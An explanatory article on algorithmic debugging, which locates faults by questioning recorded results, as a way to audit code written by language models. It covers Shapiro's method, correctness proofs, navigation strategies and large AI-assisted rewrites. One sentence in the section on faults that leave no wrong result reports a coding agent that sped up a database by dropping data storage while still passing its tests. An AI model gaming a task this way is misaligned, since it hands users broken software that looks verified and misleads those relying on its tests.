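# Algorithmic debugging as a way to audit code written by language models, compared with reading it

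## What algorithmic debugging is and what it is compared with

Algorithmic debugging, also called declarative debugging, is a method for finding the faulty part of a program by asking questions about its results. After a run returns a wrong result, a debugging tool identifies the smaller computations that produced it and asks, one at a time, whether each gave the intended result. Each answer narrows the search until a single piece of code is identified as faulty. Ehud Shapiro, then a doctoral student at Yale, introduced the method in *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (1982).

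The simplest alternative to algorithmic debugging is to read the code and judge from the text whether it is right. Which method finds more errors now matters in practice, because large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs longer than anyone is likely to read in full.

### An invoice that comes out wrong

A program consists largely of routines, which are named pieces of code that other code can call. The caller hands over some inputs and the routine hands back a result. Suppose a shop charges 20% tax and gives members 10% off any order of 100 or more. Four routines, written in the language Python, work out the bill:

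```python
def invoice(items, member):
    total = subtotal(items)
    reduced = total - discount(total, member)
    return add_tax(reduced)

def subtotal(items):
    return sum(items)

def discount(amount, member):
    if member and amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.10
    return 0

def add_tax(amount):
    return amount * 1.20
```

A member orders two items, priced at 60 and 40. The bill should be 108, because the discount reduces the total from 100 to 90 and the tax then raises it to 108. The program returns 120. Debugging starts from this result, which is known to be wrong and is called the symptom.

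The tool now repeats the run and records it as an execution tree. Each node of the tree is one call, with its inputs and its result, and the children of a node are the calls it made. (Python's own `sum` is left out here, on the assumption that it works.)

```
invoice([60, 40], member) = 120
    subtotal([60, 40]) = 100
    discount(100, member) = 0
    add_tax(100) = 120
```

Someone or something, called the oracle, has to judge these results. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) gives the usual question as "Did you expect this computation to produce this result?" The oracle is usually the person debugging, but it can also be a language model, a written specification, a test or an older version of the program. The oracle has to supply the intended behaviour, meaning what each routine is supposed to return for each input.

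| Recorded call and result | Intended? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice([60, 40], member) = 120` | No | This is the symptom. The fault lies in `invoice` or in something it called. |
| `subtotal([60, 40]) = 100` | Yes | The search leaves `subtotal` alone. |
| `discount(100, member) = 0` | No | The result should have been 10. `discount` calls nothing, so the blame falls on it. |

The session ends there, with the faulty routine identified but not the faulty line, so someone still has to read `discount` to find the error. The routine has only four lines, so it is not hard to see that `amount > 100` means "more than 100", while the shop's rule needs "100 or more", which is `>=` in Python.

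Two of the four routines contributed to the figure of 120 without being at fault. `invoice` returned it and the oracle rejected it, but the code of `invoice` is correct. It subtracted the discount it received and passed the rest on for tax. Caballero and colleagues give the principle as "garbage in, garbage out", which means that a routine can return a wrong result because a routine it relied on gave it a wrong one. A node is therefore called buggy only if its result is wrong and its children's results are all right, in which case the fault is in its own code. `discount(100, member) = 0` is a buggy node because its result is wrong and it has no children.

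`add_tax` is the other routine without a bug, though it is easy to suspect because 120 first appears as its result. The oracle has to judge the call as it was made, and a routine that adds 20% should return 120 for an input of 100. The input should have been 90, but that error arose outside `add_tax`. If the tool had asked about `add_tax(100) = 120`, the right answer would have been yes, even though 120 is the number the customer complained about.

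If `discount` had called another routine, say `qualifies(amount, member)`, to make the decision, the session would have gone one step deeper. `discount(100, member) = 0` would still be wrong, but it would now have a child, `qualifies(100, member) = False`, and the tool would check that result with the oracle before locating the bug. The oracle would reject it, since an order of 100 does qualify, and the tool would place the bug in `qualifies` instead of `discount`.

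### The procedure in general

The same steps work for a tree of any size. In Caballero and colleagues' version, the tool builds the tree and marks its root as wrong, because the root is the symptom. It then picks a node that the oracle has not yet judged and asks about it. If the result is right, the tool discards that node and everything beneath it. If the result is wrong, it keeps only that node and everything beneath it. It repeats this until one node remains. For the invoice, the tree shrinks from four nodes to three when the oracle accepts `subtotal`, and from three to one when it rejects `discount`. A short proof shows that the remaining node is always a buggy node of the original tree, so long as every answer is correct.

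A yes covers only one call with one set of inputs, so the code behind a discarded node may still contain a mistake. For example, `discount` correctly returns 15 for a member's order of 150, so a tool searching for a different fault in that run would drop `discount` from the search even though it contains a mistake. For similar reasons, a session ends with one fault found, and others may remain. The programmer fixes that fault, runs the program again, and starts a new session if another result is wrong.

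The navigation strategy is the rule for picking the next node. The invoice session worked from the top down. Shapiro's thesis described a bottom-up strategy, single stepping, which starts with the calls that made no calls of their own and works upward. On the invoice, it would lead to the same two questions, about `subtotal` and then about `discount`. On a run with thousands of calls, the choice of strategy can determine whether a person has the patience to finish, and the thesis already included one that needs fewer questions, divide-and-query.

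Some tools accept answers other than yes and no. The oracle can answer "don't know" to skip a hard question, or "inadmissible" for a call that should never have happened. For example, `discount(-5, member)` is inadmissible because there is no right discount on a negative order, so the fault must lie in whatever produced the -5. The earlier call `add_tax(100)` is admissible because 100 is an ordinary amount to tax, even though it was the wrong amount for this customer.

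One way to record the tree is to rewrite the program automatically so that each routine returns both its normal result and a record of how it got there. According to Caballero and colleagues, the rewritten program usually runs much slower and needs much more memory. Many tools therefore hook into the system that runs the program instead, and some build only the branches that the search reaches.

The unit of blame can be any step of a computation, not just a routine, as long as the step has a result, an identifiable piece of code is responsible for it, and one can tell which other steps it depended on. Routines are the usual choice because programmers already divide their code that way and have some idea of what each one is for. How well the method works on a given program depends a good deal on how easily someone can say what each routine should return. This is easy for `discount(100, member)`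 but harder for a routine that returns a structure with ten thousand entries.

### Shapiro's Prolog and after

Shapiro worked out the method in a Yale doctoral thesis of 1982, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983). It dealt with programs in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules and a run is an attempt to prove a statement from them. The idea of a buggy node is especially tidy there. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, who put a language model in the oracle's place, restate it as follows. Let M be the set of statements that ought to be true, which logic programmers call the intended interpretation. Suppose the program has used a rule to conclude H from the statements B₁, …, Bₖ:

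H ← B₁, …, Bₖ

The rule is wrong if every Bᵢ belongs to M and H does not, meaning that its premises are true but its conclusion is false.

The same test applies to the invoice. The conclusion that the bill is 120 has three premises: the subtotal is 100, the discount is 0, and 100 with tax comes to 120. The conclusion is false, but so is the premise about the discount, so the test does not place the bug in `invoice`. The conclusion that the discount is 0 is also false and has no premises (k = 0), so the test places the bug in the code that computed it.

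A Prolog program can also go wrong by failing to prove something true. Shapiro's method covered these missing answers as well as wrong ones. For a missing answer, the questions are about whether a set of answers is complete, and the method attributes the error to all the rules for a routine together, because there is no wrong answer to trace to a single rule.

After Prolog, researchers built algorithmic debuggers for functional languages (in which programs consist of functions in roughly the mathematical sense), object-oriented languages such as Java, and database queries. Caballero and colleagues reviewed 35 years of such tools in 2017 and judged that the technique had not yet moved from academia into industry.

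### Programs written faster than anyone can read them

What has changed since then is who writes the code and how quickly. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, tells it, the old version came to 535,496 lines without comments. The translation took 11 days. About 64 copies of the model worked at once when the project was busiest, and at its peak they produced some 1,300 lines a minute. The change that Sumner finally merged added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

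A person who read one line per second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would need 35 working days to read a million lines, three times as long as the models took to write them.

GitHub followed with a project of similar size. In September, Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, described translating the software that runs the company's coding agent into 800,000 lines of Rust, a rewrite that would not have been affordable before AI agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). A pull request is a set of changes that colleagues review before it is added to the main program. If those 128 contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines,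 according to a heading in Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) discusses both projects alongside recent or planned rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has overturned the old advice never to rewrite a working program from scratch.

Bun and the Copilot software are translations, so they are easier to check than most code written by models. The old program still exists, and anyone who doubts a result of the new one can run the old one and compare. A program that a model has written from a paragraph of instructions has no older version to show what each routine should return.

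### Reading, and four measures of "better"

Reading means judging code from its text, without questions about recorded results. People and language models can both do it, and Sumner's project used both. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. They saw the changed lines but none of the reasoning behind them, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner also read a good deal of the code in person, with the Zig and the Rust side by side. Sumner relied at least as heavily on running the tests, but this is neither reading nor algorithmic debugging, since a failed test only supplies a symptom whose cause must then be found.

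In the invoice example, a reader would check the four routines against the shop's rules and stop at `amount > 100`. The reader can find this mistake before any member has placed an order of exactly 100. That is an advantage in an audit, which looks for faults whether or not anyone has seen a failure. But the reader must know what the code is meant to do, just as the oracle did. Someone who does not know whether the discount begins at 100 or just above it will find nothing wrong with the line, and will be equally unable to say whether `discount(100, member) = 0` is correct.

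One of the faults in Bun shows how the text of code can mislead. Zig and Rust both have assertions, which check that some condition holds. One assertion in the Zig code contained a call that added a file to the records the program uses to refresh a web page during development. The Rust version was almost word for word the same, but the Rust form of the assertion disappears from the finished release, along with the call inside it, so page refreshing broke in certain cases. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after it, and attributes most of them to code that reads identically in the two languages but behaves differently.

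Sumner did not use algorithmic debugging on this fault, but it would work as follows. The call would be absent from a tree recorded from the release version. The routine that should have made the call would have a wrong result but no child with a wrong result, so algorithmic debugging would correctly identify that routine as the faulty one. The missing call was meant to change stored data, so this would work only if the tree counted such changes as part of a routine's result and the oracle noticed that one of them had not happened.

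Whether asking questions about a program's results works better than reading its code depends on which of four useful measures one chooses: how many faults each method finds, how accurately it locates them, how much time or computation it takes, and which kinds of fault it covers.

The most obvious measure is the number of faults found, but it means little without the number of false alarms, since a reader who objects to every line will miss nothing. Whether the fault is located correctly is a separate measure. Someone who reports that members are overcharged on orders of 100 has found the fault in the invoice, but whoever has to repair it still doesn't know which of four routines to open. Algorithmic debugging is most promising for locating faults, and by design it doesn't help discover the first symptom.

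Effort is harder to compare. For a person it is mostly time, and for a language model it is mostly computation, which the user pays for by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Researchers on algorithmic debugging measure effort by the number of questions in a session, which is a fair guide only when the questions are about equally hard, not when one takes a second and the next takes half an hour. Reading has no such unit, but it takes more effort as the code gets longer, whereas the number of questions depends on the structure of one run and on the strategy.

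Algorithmic debugging relies on judging whether results are right, so it can only find faults that make some result wrong. The last Zig version of Bun had a fault that made no result wrong. It failed to release about 3 megabytes of memory each time a program called it to bundle a project. After 2,000 rounds it was holding 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 in the Rust version. An oracle that checked only the values each routine returned could have judged the result right at every node of the tree.

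## What is proved about the method

When a run returns a wrong result, algorithmic debugging is guaranteed to end at a buggy node if the questions are answered correctly. Reading the code offers no such guarantee. The proof takes a few lines, holds for any programming language and requires only that the run is finite. Concluding that the node's code is faulty requires a separate proof for each language. In some languages, that conclusion does not follow unless the tree records more than inputs and return values.

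### Why a session always ends at a buggy node

A finite tree with a wrong root contains at least one buggy node, meaning a wrong node whose children are all right. The proof is by induction on the number of nodes. Suppose the claim holds for every smaller tree. If the root has no children, or all its children are right, the root itself is buggy. If some child is wrong, the subtree rooted at that child is a smaller tree with a wrong root, so it contains a buggy node.

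A debugging tool discards most of the tree without asking about it, so a proof must also show that at least one buggy node always remains. When the answer to a question is no, the tool keeps only the rejected node and everything beneath it. The root of this smaller tree is wrong, so the tree contains a buggy node. That node is also buggy in the original tree, because the tool kept all its children.

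After a yes, the tool removes the accepted node and everything beneath it. The root of the remaining tree is still wrong, so the tree still contains a buggy node. Removing the accepted node cannot make its parent look buggy by hiding a wrong child, because the accepted node's result is right. Each answer removes at least one node, so the session must end.

The discarded part can even contain wrong results. In *A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies*, Silva (2011) notes that two wrong results can cancel out. Suppose one routine returns 6 instead of 5, another returns 4 instead of 3, and their caller subtracts the second from the first. The caller returns 2, which is correct, and answering yes to that result removes both faults from the search. Silva also notes that the fault a session finds may not be the one that caused the symptom, since a run can contain several buggy nodes. This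 is inconvenient when looking for the cause of a particular failure, but any fault is worth finding in an audit.

### From a buggy node to faulty code

In logic programming, it follows almost directly that a buggy node identifies an incorrect rule. The execution tree is a proof, and each node together with its children is an instance of one rule, H ← B₁, …, Bₖ. At a buggy node, every premise belongs to the intended interpretation M but the conclusion does not, which is Shapiro's test for a wrong rule. A rule means that its conclusion holds whenever its premises do, so this instance is a counterexample and the rule is incorrect. *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) starts instead from correct instances and argues that if a proof contained no faulty instance, its root would have to be correct.

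Caballero and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Shapiro, a Prolog program for quicksort. Quicksort takes the first element of a list, splits the other elements into those no larger than it and those larger, and sorts each group. The splitting is the job of `partition(L, Y, L1, L2)`, which should put the elements of L up to Y into L1 and the larger ones into L2. One of its rules reads:

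```prolog
partition([X|L], Y, L1, [X|L2]) :- partition(L, Y, L1, L2).
```

The rule puts the first element, X, among the larger ones without checking that it is larger than Y, so the program returns [2,1] unchanged. Working from the top down, the tool first asks whether `partition([1], 2, [], [1])` is correct. The answer is no, because 1 is not larger than 2. The tool then asks about that node's only child, `partition([], 2, [], [])`, and the answer is yes, because an empty list splits into two empty lists. Here k = 1, the premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the tool identifies this rule as faulty after two questions.

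Drabent (2023) stresses in *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* that the user, who acts as the oracle, can locate an error without looking at the program. Like someone reading the code, the oracle must know what the program is intended to do, but it needs only the recorded results and does not have to understand the code.

In most other languages a node stands for a call to a routine, and the proof needs the further premise that a correct routine returns the right result whenever the calls it makes do what they should. The tree must therefore show everything those calls did. Caballero and colleagues give the example of a Pascal function `f` that returns twice its input and also adds 1 to a variable `b` defined outside it. Recording the call as `f(2) = 4` leaves out the change to `b`.

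Suppose that `f` should have added 2 to `b`, and that its caller then returns `b` times 10. The oracle rejects the caller's result and accepts `f(2) = 4`, so the tool blames the caller, whose code is correct, even though every answer was right about what the tree displayed. Recording `b` before and after the call, for example as 2 and 3, lets the oracle reject the node for `f`. In an object-oriented language such as Java, the record has to include the state of the objects involved, which can be large.

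Lazy functional languages compute a value only when something needs it, so the oracle may have to judge a call whose input or result is only partly computed. Caballero and colleagues describe a function `from` that should list the whole numbers upward from its input but repeats the input instead. If the rest of the program uses only two elements of the list, the tree records `from 0 = 0 : 0 : ?`, where the question mark stands for the part the program never computed. The oracle must decide whether any value of the question mark would make this the intended result. No value would, because the second element should be 1. When a question mark appears in an input, the oracle must instead decide whether the result is right for every value the question mark could take.

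Even the existence proof needs changing for the database language Datalog. If a database has two rules, one deriving `p` from `q` and the other deriving `q` from `p`, Datalog returns nothing for either, even when both should hold for some item a. Each wrong result is caused by the other, so neither is a buggy node. The induction does not apply because the dependencies form a circle instead of a tree. Debuggers for Datalog therefore search a graph and can also identify a whole circle of wrong nodes as the bug.

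### Missing answers

A Prolog query can have many answers, and Qiu and colleagues mention a program that misses some of them. It should work out which places one can reach from which, but covers only journeys of two steps:

reachable(X, Z) ← edge(X, Y), edge(Y, Z)

Given edges from a to b, b to c and c to d, the program finds that c is reachable from a, but not that d is. No instance of the rule is faulty, because a place two steps away is reachable. The fault is that the rules for `reachable` together do not cover paths of three steps.

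The example fits Drabent's definition of this kind of error. A routine is incomplete if a required answer belongs to M, but no instance of the routine's rules with only true premises has that answer as its conclusion. Under the rule above, d is reachable from a only if some place is one step from a and one step before d, and there is no such place. The tree, the questions and the verdict change accordingly.

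| | Wrong answer | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| A node is | one answer that the program derived | a call with all the answers it returned |
| Its children are | the answers that served as premises | the calls made by every rule the program tried |
| The question is | Is this answer true? | Is a required answer missing from this list? |
| The tool blames | one rule | the whole routine |

Drabent shows that a single procedure can handle both. In each case the oracle decides whether a node is a symptom, and the tool looks for a symptom whose children are not symptoms. The existence proof and the argument about pruning therefore apply to both without change.

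Questions about missing answers are generally harder because the oracle has to consider a whole list of answers, but they are simple when a call returned none. *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming. Examples* (2020) contains a session on a sorting program that found no answer for [3,2,1]. The tool asked whether there should be an answer for sorting [2,1], for sorting [1], and for inserting 1 into an empty list, and the user replied yes each time. The program had found no answer for any of these, so each yes reported another failure, and after three questions the tool located the error in the insertion routine.

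Quicksort's failure on [2,1] counts as both kinds of error, since the program returned a wrong list and missed the right one. Caballero and colleagues recommend starting from the wrong answer in such cases, because the debugging sessions are usually simpler. The distinction disappears in functional languages because a call has at most one result, so a tool can record a failed call as returning a special value, "error", and ask whether that was intended.

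The debugger for Mercury, a language that combines logic and functional programming, deals with two further kinds of bug. One is an exception (an error signal that interrupts a program) that some routine should have handled. The other is an inadmissible call that makes the calling routine go wrong. The debugger does not count the call itself as wrong, so it locates the bug in the routine that made the call.

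### Which node to ask about next

Since pruning is safe, the tool can ask about the nodes in any order, and the order affects only the number of questions. Silva compares the navigation strategies on a program that adds 1 and 2, squares the sum in three ways and checks that the three squares agree. The third way gives the wrong result because `sum2` adds two numbers it should multiply. The run has 27 nodes. The tree below omits 14 nodes with correct results. The numbers on the right give the size of each subtree (a node and everything beneath it) in the full tree.

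```
main = False                              27
    sqrtest [1,2] = False                 26
        test (9,9,8) = False               1
        computs 3 = (9,9,8)               21
            comput1 3 = 9                  2
            comput2 3 = 9                  9
            comput3 3 = 8                  9
                listsum [6,2] = 8          3
                partialsums 3 = [6,2]      5
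                    sum1 3 = 6             2
                    sum2 3 = 2             2
                        decr 3 = 2         1
        listsum [1,2] = 3                  3
```

In single stepping, the bottom-up strategy, the oracle is questioned about a node only after accepting all its children, so the first node the oracle rejects is buggy. This run takes 19 questions, most of them about routines that worked.

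In the top-down strategy, the tool asks about the root's children in turn until the oracle rejects one, then does the same with that node's children, and so follows a path of wrong results. This takes 11 questions here, or 12 in Silva's count, which includes the root. The heaviest-first variant, in which the tool starts with the child that has the largest subtree, takes 8 questions instead of 11.

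Divide and query ignores the path and tries to halve the tree. In Shapiro's version the tool picks the largest subtree that contains no more than half of the remaining nodes. Half of 27 is 13.5, and the largest subtrees below that size belong to `comput2` and `comput3`, with 9 nodes each. The tool asks about `comput2`, and the yes leaves 18 nodes. It asks about `comput3`, and the no leaves 9. It then asks about `listsum [6,2]` (yes, leaving 6), `sum1` (yes, leaving 4), `sum2` (no, leaving 2) and `decr` (yes, leaving only `sum2`). That makes six questions. (Silva's listing has the last two in the opposite order, with the same total.)

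How much halving helps depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose the outermost result is wrong in a chain of 1,000 nested calls, where each call but the last makes one other. The tool first asks whether the 501st call returned the right result. A no narrows the search to the lower 500 calls, and a yes to the upper 500. Each later answer roughly halves the remaining calls, so ten questions are enough, while the top-down strategy could need 999.

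Now suppose the outermost call made the other 999 directly, and none of them made any calls. A no ends the session at once, but each yes removes only one node. If the fault is in the outermost routine, the oracle has to accept all 999 results before the tool can blame it. No strategy can avoid this, because a node is buggy only if every one of its children is right. (Silva makes the same comparison with 100 nodes but has the two cases the wrong way round.)

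A general bound lies between these extremes. Let n be the number of nodes and b the largest number of children that any node has. Starting from the root, keep moving to the child with the largest subtree while that subtree contains more than half of the nodes, and call the last such node v. Ask about v, unless it is the root. A yes removes more than half of the tree. After a no, only v and the nodes beneath it remain, and none of v's children has a subtree larger than n/2. Ask about these children one at a time. The first no leaves at most n/2 nodes, and if every answer is yes, v is the buggy node. So at most b + 1 questions halve the tree or end the session, and the whole session takes at most about (b + 1) log₂ n questions.

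Silva gives the worst case for divide and query as of order b log₂ n, which agrees with this argument, but describes b as the average number of children, when it has to be the maximum. In a tree whose root has 500 childless children and one more child that starts a chain of 499 calls, the nodes that have children have about two on average. That average would suggest about 20 questions, but it takes at least 500 to establish that the root is buggy. Caballero and colleagues print the bound as O(N · log N). If N is the number of nodes, they cannot have meant this, since asking about every node once would take only N questions.

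Later researchers improved the halving. In 1993 Hirunkitti and Hogger observed that a subtree slightly larger than half may divide the tree better than the largest one below half. With 9 nodes left in Silva's example, `partialsums`, with 5, is closer to half than `listsum [6,2]`, with 3. *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) leaves the node being asked about out of both sides, because once the oracle has answered, that node is either no longer a suspect or the known-wrong root. If Down is the number of suspects beneath a node and Up the number elsewhere in the tree, the best node is the one for which Up and Down are closest.

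Insa and Silva prove that their algorithm always finds such a node. When the root is known to be wrong and all nodes are equally suspect, the 1993 version already makes the best split. The new one helps when some nodes are likelier to be faulty than others, or when no result is yet known to be wrong, as can happen in an audit. For example, a chain of three calls might have four equally likely possibilities: a fault in any one of the calls, or no fault. Asking about the middle call first always takes two questions. Asking about the innermost call first takes one, two, three or three questions, depending on which possibility is true, for an average of 2.25. The 1993 rule ranks these two choices equally. The proof shows that each split is the best available, but not that a series of best splits makes the shortest possible session.

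Insa and Silva also ran the strategies on 28 Java programs, treating each node in turn as the buggy one and assuming every answer was right. The table gives the average share of nodes that needed an answer under each strategy, next to the counts for the examples above.

| Strategy | Silva's 27 nodes | Chain of 1,000 | Root with 999 children | 28 Java programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stepping | 19 | up to 999 | up to 999 | 51.19% |
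| Top-down | 11 | up to 999 | up to 999 | 20.98% |
| Divide and query (Shapiro) | 6 | 10 | up to 999 | 14.58% |
| Optimal divide and query | 6 | 10 | up to 999 | 13.34% |

The programs differ more than the averages show. On a recursive Fibonacci program with 4,619 nodes, the optimal strategy needed roughly 12 questions, which is about 0.27% of the nodes and close to log₂ of 4,619. A run of Javassist, a real Java library, had only 1,357 nodes but took about 59 questions, presumably because its tree was wider.

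### Changing the shape of the tree

Wide trees can require the most questions, so some researchers change the tree before the questions begin. Loops are a common cause of width. A loop that calls a routine `step` 999 times gives its caller 999 children. Loop expansion rewrites the loop as a routine that performs one round and then calls itself for the rest. The tree then has 999 nested rounds, each with one call to `step`, and divide and query needs about 11 questions instead of up to 999. The session can also identify the round that went wrong. But Caballero and colleagues note that the new questions are hard to answer because they concern routines that no programmer wrote. For example, the oracle might have to say what rounds 500 to 999 should produce from the values left by round 499.

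Tree compression works in the opposite direction by merging nodes that share the same code. When a short routine for joining lists adds [5,6] to [1,2,3,4], it calls itself until the first list is empty, which makes a chain of five nodes. Four of them use the same rule, so a bug in any of the four is a bug in that rule. Compression leaves two nodes and at most two questions. But if a tool compressed the 999 nested rounds into one node, all 999 calls to `step` would become that node's children, and the tree would be as wide as before. Researchers therefore proposed compressing only some parts, depending on the strategy.

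A third transformation, balancing, adds nodes. The tool groups the children of a wide node and gives each group a new parent that stands for the group's combined execution. One answer about the new parent can then clear the whole group. With nested groups, 999 children again take about ten questions. If the calls build up one running total, the oracle may be able to judge 500 of them by checking one number. But the oracle has to judge unrelated calls one by one to answer the same question, so asking fewer questions saves little work. Caballero and colleagues allow for this by estimating session length as the time to build the tree plus the time to answer each question.

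### Where the guarantee stops

Recording variables before and after a call handles side effects inside the program, but not input and output in general. Caballero and colleagues give the example of a call that queries a database for everyone older than 42. To judge the answer, the oracle needs to see the database as it was during the call. It must also see the database afterwards to know whether the call changed anything. A tool often cannot save the state of a database, let alone that of a remote service, and if it can, it must also display that state in a form that someone can judge.

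Concurrent programs, in which several parts run at once, are hard to represent as a tree because the parts affect each other while they run. Rerunning a program to record it may also change the order of events and so hide the symptom. In 2017 Caballero and colleagues knew of only one algorithmic debugger that could handle concurrency, a tool for the language Erlang.

A run that never ends has no final result to reject. The induction also fails, because every call in an infinite chain can be wrong, leaving no last wrong call. Caballero and colleagues knew of no algorithmic debugging technique for such runs, and suggested letting the user stop the program and debug the part of the tree recorded so far. Drabent, however, credits Shapiro's original thesis with an algorithm for diagnosing non-termination as well as wrong and missing answers.

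The last limit is how precisely the method can locate an error. In Prolog it can narrow the error to a single rule, but Drabent argues that it can go no further, because a programmer can usually repair a faulty rule in several ways, each leaving different parts of it unchanged. *Correctness and completeness of logic programs* (2014) makes a similar point about missing answers, which the method can trace only to a whole routine. The session can't show whether part of the routine is wrong or a rule is missing. In the `reachable` program, for instance, a programmer could change the existing rule or add new ones.

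In most other languages the verdict covers an entire routine, including lines that did not run in the faulty call. A tool can remove those lines with program slicing, which picks out the code that contributed to a given result. The Erlang debugger can also continue inside a routine with questions about its branches, but the user then has to answer more questions, and harder ones.

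## What an audit lacks: a known failure and a known intention

A session is guaranteed to end at a buggy node only if the user has seen a wrong result and knows what each routine should have returned. According to Mercury's manual, its debugger starts from "an event that exhibits a bug" and relies on "knowledge of the intended interpretation of the program". Someone auditing code that a language model has just written may have neither a wrong result to start from nor that knowledge.

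### Faults that leave no wrong result

Suppose the member's order comes to 150 instead of 100. The run now looks like this:

```
invoice([90, 60], member) = 162
    subtotal([90, 60]) = 150
    discount(150, member) = 15
    add_tax(135) = 162
```

Every result is right, so the tree has no buggy node, although `discount` still contains `amount > 100`.

An audit is even less able to check code that never runs, because the tree has nodes only for calls that happened. If the shop's program also had a refund routine, a tree recorded from a sale would not include it. A call may also run only part of a routine. For a customer who is not a member, `discount` returns 0 without comparing the amount with 100.

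Insecure code can return correct results for years. A routine that looks up customers by pasting the typed name into a database command works for every ordinary name. It gives a wrong result only when the name itself contains a command, which only an attacker would think to type. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious security holes in open-source programs, all of which had gone undetected through decades of expert review.

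Wasteful code, such as the old version of Bun that failed to release memory, may never return a wrong result. Trying to remove waste can introduce a different fault. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data. The database passed its tests, and an oracle that judged only the results in those test runs would probably have accepted them too.

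### Producing a symptom

An auditor who wants to use algorithmic debugging must therefore find a failure first. The most direct way is to write a test, which is an input together with the result it should give. A test with an order of exactly 100 and an expected bill of 108 produces the symptom from the original session, but someone has to think of testing that amount.

A program can generate the inputs instead. If it picks 1,000 members' orders at random from the whole-pound amounts between £1 and £1,000, there is a 37% chance that none is exactly £100. If the amounts include pence, the chance is about 99%.

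Generated inputs also come without expected results. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, usually gets round this by watching for crashes, but a program can overcharge a customer without crashing. A tester can instead state a property that every result must have. Caballero and colleagues give the example of a sorting routine whose result must be in order. A result that is out of order is wrong, but one that is in order may still be missing half the list, so the property cannot show that a result is correct unless it also requires the result to contain the same elements as the input.

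You can also notice a wrong result by comparing two independently written versions of a program. If only one result can be right and the versions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to work out the right result beforehand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ALGO*, tried this on programming-contest problems, which are hard largely because the solution has to be fast. They asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for a simple version that tries every possibility, however long it takes. On problems from the practice site LeetCode, 88.5% of these slow versions were right, compared with 41.2% when ChatGPT aimed for a fast solution. ALGO then ran the slow version and a fast candidate on small random inputs and reported any inputs on which their results differed.

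Its verdicts matched those of LeetCode's judge 75% of the time. The judge also rejects programs that are too slow, which comparing results cannot detect.

The slow versions had no advantage on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with detailed descriptions. ChatGPT solved 70.1% of these tasks with programs that tried every possibility and 72.5% with programs meant to be efficient. The invoice is more like these tasks, since a slower way to compute the discount would be no easier to get right. If the shop's written request had mistakenly offered the discount on "orders over 100", every version that followed the request would contain the same fault.

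An auditor could also skip the search for a symptom and ask about the nodes of a run that looks right. This takes many more questions, because the reductions described earlier all depend on a wrong result. Once the auditor accepts the root, the usual rule discards the entire tree, so finding faults that cancel out would mean ignoring that rule and asking about every node. With a symptom, the Fibonacci run with 4,619 nodes needed about 12 questions, which would take two minutes at ten seconds each. Asking about all 4,619 nodes would take nearly 13 hours. Even then, the auditor may miss the fault. For the order of 150, the auditor would correctly answer yes to all four questions and still not find it.

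It makes more sense to choose the calls. The auditor can run `discount` directly on 99, 100 and 101 and judge the three results, without placing an order. This is testing by hand, but if a result is wrong, it becomes the symptom for a session on that routine and the routines it called. Caballero and colleagues recommend saving such answers as unit tests, which test single routines, so that nobody has to give them again after the program changes.

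### Routines that nobody asked for

Even with a symptom, the oracle has to know what each routine in the search should return. A programmer decides this while writing a program by hand, but someone who asked a language model for the program may have decided only what the whole should do. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) describes AI agents as leaving "a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write.

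Suppose the shop charges 3 per item for delivery, including free samples, and a model writes this:

```python
def delivery(items):
    return 3 * len(clean(items))

def clean(items):
    return [price for price in items if price > 0]
```

An order with two paid items and a free sample should cost 9 to deliver, but the program returns 6:

```
delivery([60, 0, 40]) = 6
    clean([60, 0, 40]) = [60, 40]
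```

The shop's owner can tell that the 6 is wrong, but may not know whether `clean` was supposed to remove the free sample, because the owner never asked for such a routine and may not know it exists. If `clean` should have kept the sample, the fault is there. But if `clean` is meant to remove items with no price, the fault is in `delivery`, which should have counted the original list. Fixing either routine would correct the charge, so the wrong charge alone doesn't show which one is at fault.

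This is a serious objection to using the method on LLM-written code, but the proofs require only that every answer in the session fits one set of intended behaviours, even if nobody had those intentions beforehand. The owner could decide on the spot that `clean` should keep free samples, answer no, and have `clean` rewritten. The tool would have located a routine that conflicts with that decision.

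Deciding what a routine should do takes more work than remembering what it was meant to do. Other routines may rely on `clean` to remove free items, so the owner would have to read their code before changing it, which the questions were supposed to make unnecessary. Someone reading `delivery` and `clean` side by side can also see that they conflict before deciding which is at fault.

### Answers other than yes and no

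For an oracle who cannot fairly say yes or no, Caballero and colleagues list three other answers that a tool should accept.

| Answer | What the tool does next |
|---|---|
| Inadmissible | It looks outside the call for whatever supplied the bad input. |
| Don't know | It asks about other calls and returns to this one only if it has no other choice. |
| Trusted | It accepts every call to the same routine without asking. |

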